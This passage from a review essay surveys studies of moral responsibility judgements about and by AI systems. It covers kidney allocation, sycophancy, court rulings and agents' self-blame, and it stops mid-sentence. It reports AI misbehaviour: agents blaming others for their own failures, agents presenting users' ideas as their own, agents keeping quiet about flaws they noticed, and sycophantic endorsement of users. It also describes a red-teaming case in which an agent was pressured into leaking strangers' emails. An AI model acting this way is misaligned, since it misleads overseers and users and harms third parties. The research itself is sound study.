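*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes two cases in which people judge machines more harshly than humans. People accept a human's decision to forcibly medicate a patient but reject the same decision from a machine. They also let human lifeguards choose whom to rescue, but condemn a robot that saves two drunk people who caused an accident instead of their one innocent victim. However, they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that violate a patient's autonomy.

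In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found resistance to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind.

Other researchers have found little difference in how people judge humans and machines. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies in which people wanted self-driving cars and human drivers to make similar choices in road accidents. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents for violating norms, and that it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. The results may depend on how capable the machine seems. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, found that people judge a machine more like a human when they think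 it can plan and act for itself. If so, the differences that researchers found with simple robots may be smaller for an agent that can run a file server, but hardly any of these experiments involved such an agent.

### Blame after harm and after luck

People can agree about what a machine should do and still react differently when it does something else. Stuart and Kneer asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of twelve versions of the story. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

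People's ratings of how wrong the action was depended mostly on what Jarvis knew, and hardly at all on whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Knowledge had the largest effect on blame too. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed it less than a robot that had taken the same risk and been lucky with the weather. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually assign more blame when the outcome is bad.

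The evidence for the effect is fairly thin. Researchers usually call a difference significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance alone. That figure was 4.7% for a robot that knew the risk and 7.8% for one that didn't. Stuart and Kneer also mention a study of self-driving cars with the opposite result, in which people blamed AI drivers more than human ones, especially when the accident was worse. Perhaps the fertiliser story makes it easier to think of a human culprit, because it begins with a company that sells the potatoes.

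That would fit the explanation Stuart and Kneer favoured in an earlier version of the paper. Once somebody has been hurt, people may look harder for a human who is really responsible, rather than let responsibility rest with a machine. Stuart and Kneer also suggested that people use blame to teach, and would rather teach the robot after a lucky escape but the humans in charge after a disaster. Or people may blame to make an example of someone, which wouldn't work on robots, because unplugging one doesn't deter the rest.

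People saw the robot as more than a tool. They were as willing to say that it "knew" about the pollution as that the employee did, even when they could choose a more cautious phrase such as "had information". In a related experiment with 347 people, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) found that participants blamed an AI system more when it seemed more sophisticated. They also blamed its human user less, apparently because blame shifted from the user to the AI.

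These reactions might be a sensible way to find the right human to blame, but they would be bad training data. Stuart and Kneer warn that an AI system trained on them would receive milder criticism for poisoning people than for a near miss. Over time, it could learn to prefer the riskier choice.

### Norms for designers

Most of these experiments don't mention that somebody built the robot to do what it does, but Chen and Xie's does. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 US adults one of four versions of the runaway mine train story. The one at the switch was a repairman in the first version, an advanced repair robot in the second, and in the third the same robot with an added statement that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, participants judged the engineers for programming the robot to divert the train. Everyone answered yes or no to whether sacrificing the one miner was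 permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no clear difference in how people judged the repairman and the robot, whereas Malle's team had found one in 2015. The 5.6-point gap in the second column could easily be chance. Kneer and Viehoff had suggested that people are unlikely to judge humans and robots differently in dilemmas like this one, where most already favour saving the larger number.

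Mentioning the engineers made people more reluctant to sacrifice the miner. The evidence is clearest in the answers about what should happen, where both versions with engineers differed significantly from the plain robot. Several other contrasts were close to the significance threshold. For permissibility, Chen and Xie found p-values of 0.029 for the robot with its engineers against the plain robot, 0.053 for the engineers against the plain robot, and 0.050 for the engineers against the repairman. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that people judge a robot differently when they think about who made it, and weaker evidence that they hold designers to stricter norms than the repairman.

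The experiment also measured permissibility rather than blame. Someone might forbid the sacrifice and still not blame a repairman who made it in a panic. Even the two questions Chen and Xie asked sometimes drew different answers, with 89 people saying the sacrifice was impermissible but should happen anyway.

It's odd that mentioning the engineers mattered, because the plain robot must have had engineers too. Chen and Xie suggest that people dislike turning a tragic exception into a rule for every future case. This complicates the argument from repetition. A developer may think that choices repeated millions of times should be judged by their expected results, while the public may be more reluctant to accept such a calculation once it becomes a policy.

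People may also object to giving a machine this kind of decision at all. In Chen and Xie's study, 7.6% of those who explained their judgement of the plain robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, and 12.4% did so when the engineers were mentioned. But a language model sorted these explanations, and Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory. They didn't say whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and people might judge a developer less strictly for behaviour that a model picked up in training.

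Chen and Xie conclude that developers could aim for any of three sets of norms: those for a person in the situation, those for a machine in it, and those for someone designing that machine. People might forgive an employee for deleting the folder "old_scans" after a glance at its name. They might expect an agent to open the folder first, since an agent can read a hundred files in the time an employee takes to read one. And they might think that no developer should sell an agent that can delete files permanently without asking. Here the developer can satisfy everyone by building to the strictest norm. That doesn't work in the mine, where a robot that refuses to touch the switch lets four people die.

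## How do language models judge other people's responsibility?

People already ask language models who was in the wrong. Researchers usually study the models' answers by giving them stories that human participants have rated. A model's answers can match people's on whether someone is responsible but differ on why he acted or what should happen to him, so the result depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

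### Who should get the kidney?

Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. Patient A has no history of harmful habits. Patient B drank heavily, which contributed to his kidney disease. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave stories like this to 12 language models and compared their answers with those people gave in an earlier study. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, for 19 configurations in all. Replacing the drinking with drug use, smoking or a poor diet in some stories made little difference.

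In one set of stories, Patient A receives the kidney because of Patient B's drinking. People and models rated from 1 to 5 how responsible Patient B was for the drinking, for the disease and for missing out on the kidney. For the drinking, people averaged 4.42 and models 4.43. Models with extended reasoning also gave ratings close to people's for the disease and the missed kidney, while models without it held Patient B less responsible for both. If he had quit drinking after his diagnosis, both people and models held him less responsible for missing out on the kidney, but about as responsible for having drunk.

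Another set asked who should get the kidney. Respondents could choose Patient A, choose Patient B (who had since given up the habit) or leave it to chance. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest left it to chance. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Most configurations left it to chance in nearly every trial, but Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A, which made it harsher than people. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave Patient B the kidney in about a fifth of trials.

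Respondents also rated whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit. On a seven-point scale, models averaged 5.6 and people averaged 3.9, close to the midpoint. People therefore seem to have had more doubts about favouring Patient A than their choices suggest.

The models' preference for chance was more than a way to avoid the question. It persisted when Hosseini and colleagues reworded the random option as "flip a coin", and when they asked about the kidney without asking about responsibility. They also read the reasoning that some models wrote out. When a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose the random option, it usually acknowledged his responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment. This evidence is weaker because the written reasons may not be what produced the choices.

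In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, however, an earlier study by a team that included the same three researchers, models rarely chose to flip a coin between patients. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the new stories, in which the patients are otherwise identical and the habit doesn't affect how well the transplant would work. Desert is then the only reason left to prefer one patient, and most models don't choose on that basis.

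Extended reasoning widened the gap between the models' responsibility ratings and their choices about who should get the kidney. It raised the ratings in five of the seven model families that Hosseini and colleagues tested with and without it, by more than 0.7 points on average for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. Ratings from Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite hardly changed. But models that reasoned at length were, if anything, even more likely to leave the kidney to chance.

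Most models also chose at random in similar stories about lung cancer treatment and hip replacements, for which there were no human answers to compare. They chose the non-smoker 12% of the time for lung cancer, 16% for kidneys and 23% for hips. In the hip story, smoking had not caused the disease but would make recovery harder, which is a reason to consider it without blaming anyone. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning never favoured the non-smoker for a kidney or for lung treatment, but did so in 85% of the hip trials. Few models behaved like this, and the difference across all models was not statistically significant.

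### What could the patient have known?

Hosseini and colleagues also varied what Patient B knew. In one version, he knew that his habit could damage his kidneys. In another, he didn't know but could easily have found out, as most people around him had. In a third, he didn't know, had no easy way to find out, and lived among people who didn't know either.

People gave much the same answers whether Patient B knew the risk, could easily have found out, or had no way of knowing. Models held him far less responsible when he had no way of knowing, and they were less inclined to favour Patient A. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of answers that gave Patient A the kidney fell from 37.4% when Patient B knew the risk to 12.6% when he couldn't have known. But the models treated a patient who could easily have found out much like one who knew. Most philosophers would agree with this,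 since they think John had no excuse if he walked past the sign about the treadmill.

Hosseini and colleagues added versions in which a person or an AI system had told Patient B that the habit was safe. In both cases, models treated him much as if he had no access to the facts. The researchers worry that models may therefore excuse harm that other AI systems have caused, although a patient who trusted bad advice seems to have the same excuse whoever gave it.

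The models followed the standard account of human blame more closely than the humans did. Malle's path model and Cushman's experiments both suggest that Patient B's knowledge should matter, so the human answers need explaining. Hosseini and colleagues cite Cushman for the view that people often rely on intuition instead of thinking about what someone knew, but that view is hard to reconcile with his results. Perhaps participants didn't believe that anyone could be unaware of the dangers of heavy drinking or smoking.

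### A better judge or a misaligned one?

There is a good case that the models' answer is an improvement. The stories remove every medical reason to prefer Patient A, so anyone who chooses him is penalizing Patient B for his past. Calling Patient B responsible and then drawing lots is consistent with Derk Pereboom's view that people can be answerable for what they did without deserving to suffer for it. By considering what Patient B could have known, the models also protect patients who come from places where good health information is scarce.

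Someone who thinks the models are misaligned can reply that one patient has to lose out. If Patient B took a risk that Patient A avoided, a lottery gives Patient A a 50% chance of suffering the consequences of Patient B's choice. Two-thirds of the people in the earlier study apparently found this or a similar argument persuasive.

But it isn't clear that those people would want a machine to choose as they did. They said who should get the kidney, but nobody asked them what an AI system should recommend. Since people in Kneer and Viehoff's study wanted fairness more from an AI than from a human, some of those who chose Patient A might still prefer a machine to draw lots. The human participants were also mostly Western and educated. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to describe the difference without endorsing either side, because there is no consensus that a patient's behaviour should count.

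Each model was standing in for a survey participant, and anyone who had relied on the models to forecast the survey would have got the main result badly wrong. But the lottery is defensible as a model's own verdict.

Hosseini and colleagues predict a harm in hospitals. If a model agrees with a doctor that a patient is responsible for his illness, she might assume that its recommendation takes this into account. She would then trust advice based on a principle she rejects. No doctors or patients took part in the study, so it did not measure how often this would happen.

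Models and people may also agree less about responsibility than their matching averages suggest. Models were much less likely than people to say that missing out was Patient B's own "fault", while people treated "fault" and "responsible" more or less alike. When a model calls him responsible for missing out, its answer may mean little more than that his habit led to it.

### Motives behind a good act

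The same problem arises with credit. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the story to five models, which answered as simulated people of various ages and backgrounds.

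Models and people broadly agreed that reporting the fraud reflected better on the doctor than silence did, but they disagreed about why he reported it. The table shows how much the average rating changed when he reported the fraud, for the smaller human group and for the models given the same version of the story.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
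| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought the doctor who spoke up was doing his duty. They didn't think he was keener to help others than the doctor who kept quiet, and they suspected more strongly that he wanted to hurt someone. Every model judged him keener to help, and most judged him little or no more hostile. People who suspected hostility also thought less of his character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

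The doctor is fictional, so nobody can say whose reading of his motives is correct. But since people give altruistic help extra credit, a model that assumes generous motives will give credit that people would withhold. If an employee at the accounting firm told a client about the missing backups, a chatbot might praise her courage while her colleagues wondered whether she was after her manager's job. The chatbot would treat honest whistleblowers more kindly, but malicious ones could also fool it more easily. Wu and Dreher did not measure either effect.

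Their results also show that a high correlation can prove little. For character, the models' averages correlated with those of the smaller human group at 0.90 or above, but each correlation rests on only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who went to the press no better than the one who said nothing. The weaker link between hostility and character also calls for some caution, because models often gave the highest possible ratings, and bunching at the top of a scale can make a link look weaker than it is.

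### Retelling the same story

A fair judge should give the same verdict when someone retells the same events in different words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether language models do this, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways and asked four others, all now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5), to judge every version.

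When asked about the same post again, the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than chance would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. One such version kept the same quarrel but called the person who wrote the post "the main person" and removed the forum's slang.

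How often a verdict flipped depended heavily on the original verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "all at fault" 50.6%, against 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. These figures don't fit well with others in the paper, which elsewhere gives 30.2% for "no one at fault" and reports that only 12.4% of all verdicts flipped. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, the category rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the percentages.

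In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine often makes her anxious, so he asks if she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". Self-justifying remarks usually had much less effect. Across all the posts, they increased blame for the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

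Some of this instability is reasonable. A man who insists he did nothing wrong reveals something about his attitude, and "no one at fault" is often a close call. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test how often people change their minds when they hear a story retold, so the study can't show that models are less steady than people. Verdicts that depend on the format of the question are harder to defend. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Models with extended reasoning weren't noticeably steadier.

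Mentioning an emotion can also change how a model judges an act. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added openings like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to one-line descriptions of debatable acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. Pleasant emotions generally raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them. The average shifts were largest for the small model Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15, while GPT-5.1 shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24.

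They also used sets of claims that are clearly reasonable or unreasonable. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. When an emotion was added, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of the sets, while GPT-5.1 did so in at most 4%.

Remorse went against the pattern. The models rated acts as more acceptable when the person felt remorse, and less acceptable when he felt relief. People often soften toward someone who is sorry, because remorse shows that he takes the other person's complaint seriously. That is a reason to blame him less, but the models were rating the act, and if it was wrong to buy the puppy, it was still wrong when the buyer felt bad about it.

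Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' tendency, but their evidence comes from four people who rated 100 of the situations. The average rating was 3.82 without any emotion, 4.02 with a pleasant one and 4.07 with an unpleasant one. One of the four showed the same pattern as the models. A larger group could easily give a different result.

In those stories, the emotion at least belongs to the person being judged. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used passages unrelated to the case, such as descriptions of a picnic or a foul smell, which could not justify a different verdict. When they put an unpleasant passage before descriptions of other people's everyday conduct, the small model Gemma-3-4B became about 48 percentage points more likely to call the conduct wrong. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts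 on longer Reddit disputes, but in no consistent direction. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, including that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes them more helpful, though critics question those experiments.

### Taking the user's side

People who use a chatbot rarely ask for a verdict from a fixed list, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models some posts with no instructions. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no clear verdict. Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on the exact category 66% of the time, and on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all 89% of the time.

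In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, on average, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, including one about copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its members, but the researchers found similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

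They then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in a live chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table compares people who got endorsement with people who got criticism.

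| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies warm or neutral in tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, in which 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI clearly changed these effects. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effects.

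The experiments measured what people believed, wrote and said they would do immediately after reading a reply or finishing a chat, so they don't show whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. They also had no neutral condition, so part of each gap may be because criticism made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

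Some of this may also have been harmless. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already decided that the participant's character owed somebody an apology, but in the live chats nobody had established who was at fault. Some of the people who became less willing to make amends may have had nothing to make amends for, and a model that endorsed everyone would be right about them only by accident.

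Cheng and colleagues only predict the larger harms. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted them more and were about 13% more willing to ask again. From this, the researchers predict that developers will have little reason to stop models from siding with users, and that training on users' ratings will make the problem worse. They also suggest that people may come to rely on chatbots in place of friends. Their results make these outcomes plausible, but a single conversation can't show the effects of asking a chatbot about every quarrel for a year.

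A more immediate problem arises when both sides of a dispute ask a chatbot about it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Cheng and others in which models endorsed opposing accounts of the same dispute in nearly half of cases. The employee who told the agent to free some space could hear that the firm should have had backups, while the director could hear that the employee should have been more careful. Both points are fair, but if the chatbot gives each person only one of them, both may go back to work expecting an apology.

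### Models as judges in court

Models behave very differently when someone gives them a legal rule and asks them to apply it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously done with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping others commit war crimes in Yugoslavia. Half the versions included a precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal point) that supported the conviction, and the other half included one that supported overturning it. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, or mocked the court.

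GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment. The judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges who saw that version of the case did. Posner and Saran tried and failed to get GPT-4o to decide as federal judges do.

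The comparison between GPT-4o and the judges isn't perfect. GPT-4o couldn't process the full documents, so it worked from its own summaries of the longest ones. The precedents were not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them. The 25 runs are repeated answers from one model and vary only by chance, while each judge was a different person.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary case. A woman is badly hurt in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas limits such awards to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Depending on the version, the answer turns on either where the accident happened or which state has the closest connection to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people live.

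GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the party the story made more likeable. The judges seem to have disliked the limit, however. Only 31% of them applied it, although 46% should have under the designers' reading of the law. They avoided it more often under the "closest connection" test, which leaves more room for discretion, than under the fixed rule about where the accident happened.

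So some of the judges' "errors" may have been attempts to do justice to an injured woman. Posner and Saran doubt whether the "closest connection" test required the answer the designers wanted. They also point out that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down limits of this kind as unconstitutional, so judges have not always applied them without question.

Legal realists hold that judges often depart from the letter of the law for moral or practical reasons, and some think the law needs them to. Posner and Saran argue that, on this view, a court full of models like GPT-5 could endanger the rule of law instead of perfecting it. But human discretion can be hard to challenge. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy evidently influenced the judges, but they never mentioned it in their written reasons, and a defendant can't appeal against an unstated reason.

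Neither experiment affected real litigants. Both measured how closely a model followed the law in carefully prepared cases, with files containing the relevant rules and lawyers' arguments for both sides. That may be why GPT-5 was so consistent when other models wavered on a question about a cup of tea. Older models have also been erratic on legal questions. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who repeatedly asked models which side should win a legal dispute and found that some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

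## What goes wrong when an agent misjudges its own responsibility?

An agent that has just deleted a client's records is judging its own conduct, unlike a model ruling on somebody else's quarrel or lawsuit. Its view of its own responsibility can affect what it tells people and what it does next. If it decides the loss was someone else's fault, it may fail to mention a mistake that people need to know about. If it treats everything it can see as its responsibility, it may interfere in matters nobody asked it to handle.

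Researchers have found agents excusing themselves, accepting blame that belonged elsewhere, treating an instruction as a complete excuse, and taking charge of problems that weren't theirs. More human judgement would have prevented some of these failures, but people may be even more prone than agents to excuse themselves.

### Excusing itself

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults, which psychologists call the actor-observer asymmetry. For example, a man who arrives late might blame the traffic, while the colleague waiting for him thinks he is lazy. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same.

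The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of tasks that went wrong, in ten fields such as coding, customer service and translation, and told it to leave the cause unclear. In one record, the cause depends on what a user meant by "clean up". In half the records, an agent had worked for a person, and in the other half, one agent had carried out another agent's plan. Six models then read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Each time, they had to say whether the agent or something outside it was at fault.

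The table shows how many of the 100 records produced each pattern of answers. "Outward" means the model blamed something outside the agent when it played the agent, but blamed the agent when it played the auditor. "Reverse" means the opposite, and "agent both times" means it blamed the agent in both roles.

| Model | Person and agent: outward | Reverse | Agent both times | Two agents: outward | Reverse | Agent both times |
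|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |

Every model shifted blame away from itself more often than toward itself, by a net 4 to 26 records in every hundred. A model that was only wavering between the two answers would shift blame about equally in both directions, so the bias seems real, although it was small for GPT-5.1 when the other party was a person. The models also had no way to answer that both sides had contributed, which is often the fair verdict on an unclear failure, so a slight change of emphasis could look like a complete reversal.

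These records have no correct answer, so they can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its verdicts is wrong. Li and colleagues also used tasks with a cause they could check, in which a model answers a question from evidence retrieved in an earlier step. A failure is the model's fault unless the retrieval missed something essential. Three open-weight models classified only 34% to 56% of these cases correctly, and they shifted blame outward in 10% to 25%. But the prompts cast the model as either a defensive executor or a critical observer, so the models may partly have been following instructions. The researchers then trained a small model to give the same answer in both roles.

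An agent can also appear to excuse itself when it has only reported what it saw. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. The agent at each step filed a report, in which it could name the step where it thought a fault had begun. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, at one of the first five steps.

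When a different company ran each step, agents using GPT-4.1 Mini correctly identified the step where the fault began 37.2% of the time if it was another company's, but only 6.1% of the time if it was their own company's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%. The agent at the faulty step found the fault already present in the material it received, so it blamed someone earlier. The gap therefore need not mean that the agents were protecting their employers.

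The gap disappeared when Arslan compared agents at the same distance from the fault. Even when one company ran the whole chain, agents one step after the fault were right from 5.4% to 97.7% of the time, depending on where the fault began. The figures were similar when three companies shared the chain.

This doesn't undermine the benchmark results, because Li and colleagues gave each model identical records in both roles. But it means nobody should infer self-protection from an agent's reports without checking what the agent could see.

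An honest but mistaken report can still mislead whoever investigates. Arslan had another model act as an auditor and say where each fault began. In about 60% of cases in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, no agent had named the true origin. The auditor found it in 60.3% of those cases when it read the original documents, but in only 4.1% when it read the agents' reports. Deleting only the line that named a suspected step raised the auditor's accuracy with the reports to 45.2%. In cases where an agent had named the right step, the same deletion lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. A company therefore can't rely on a second model to catch the first model's mistaken explanation if the second reads only the first's report.

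People are probably worse than agents at judging their own responsibility. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired up 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, in a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine positions, and the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices. Positions further forward offered a larger reward but made it more likely that a predator would catch the pair. After each round, both players divided the credit for a success or the blame for a capture between themselves and their partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, people took 0.081 more of the credit than of the blame, while agents took 0.031 more.

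The agents were less biased but also less sensitive to who had taken the risk. After a capture, people accepted about 0.066 more of the blame for each step they had gone beyond their partner, compared with 0.036 for agents. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing a position also tended to show less bias when dividing credit and blame. Among agents, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on agents' own reports to oversee them, because an agent can divide blame fairly without choosing more considerately. They tested one fairly old model, with risk preferences assigned by prompt, so newer agents may differ.

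Making agents more like people would probably not stop them from excusing themselves, and might make it worse. People's remedy is to let someone without a stake in the matter decide. The supply chain results suggest that this works much better when the judge can examine the evidence herself.

### Accepting too much blame

In the records about a person and an agent, GPT-5.1 almost always blamed the agent, so it rarely excused itself. In 94 of 100 records, it blamed the agent both when it took the agent's role and when it took the person's, and it never cleared the agent from both roles. When the other party was another agent, that count fell from 94 to 42. GPT-5.1 may have been deferring to people, since a high standard for agents shouldn't depend so much on who the other party is.

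A more mundane explanation is that GPT-5.1, which also wrote the records, may have made the agents' mistakes easier to see than the users'. All six models blamed the agent from both roles in at least half of these records, as one would expect if the stories were lopsided. Li and colleagues say the models tend to side with the user and blame the agent disproportionately, but they add that GPT-5.1's pattern deserves further study.

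Excessive self-blame can distract people from other faults, such as the accounting firm's missing backups. It would also leave the employee with no reason to give clearer instructions next time.

Agents can also adopt a user's mistake. In *XYEval* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks. For example, a user reporting a software bug might say she thinks the problem is in a particular file. The suggestion lowered average scores in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest drop was on a set of command-line tasks, where its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant.

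The researchers also found that agents fixing bugs presented the bad idea as their own more than twice as often when a user had suggested it as when no user had. In one case, the user had blamed the way some login forms cleaned up usernames. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem," without mentioning the user.

This falls short of an admission of responsibility, because an agent may say "I think" when it agrees with a suggestion, as naturally as a person would, and another language model did the sorting. Still, anyone who reads the log to find where the error began will conclude that the agent came up with the suggestion. The user won't learn that her advice was bad, and may give it again.

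Sometimes the agent notices the problem but keeps quiet. In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models recognised the flaw in the user's idea in an average of about 92% of runs, judging by their private reasoning. With an ordinary user, they didn't tell her about it in 23% to 34% of those runs. An agent that knows about the flaw and still goes along with the idea has no good excuse, while the user, who wasn't told, has a fairly good one.

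People can exploit an agent's readiness to apologise. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands. One researcher, who didn't own the agent he was talking to, accused it of breaching his privacy, and it apologised. He then said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him the details of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. The apology left the agent making amends to someone it owed nothing, though it might have shared the emails anyway, since agents in the study did most of what strangers asked.

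A more human way of sharing blame would help here. A good contractor who followed a client's bad advice might say, "You suggested looking there, and I should have checked first," which gives each of them the right share. But people also apologise for things they didn't do, especially to angry customers. Swindlers make people feel guilty for the same reason the researcher accused the agent. A model that learned from customer-service staff might well apologise even more.

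### Treating an instruction as an excuse

An instruction can partly excuse an agent. The file agent deserves somewhat less blame because the employee told it to free some space, and it might have been fully excused if she had named the folder and said that copies existed. But few people would accept "I was told to" from someone who knew the instruction was dishonest.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models respond to such instructions. In one task, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. They earned more money for higher reports, so some asked the agent to report a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who earned money for following them. In another task, the agent had to declare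 its user's earnings from the experiment, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

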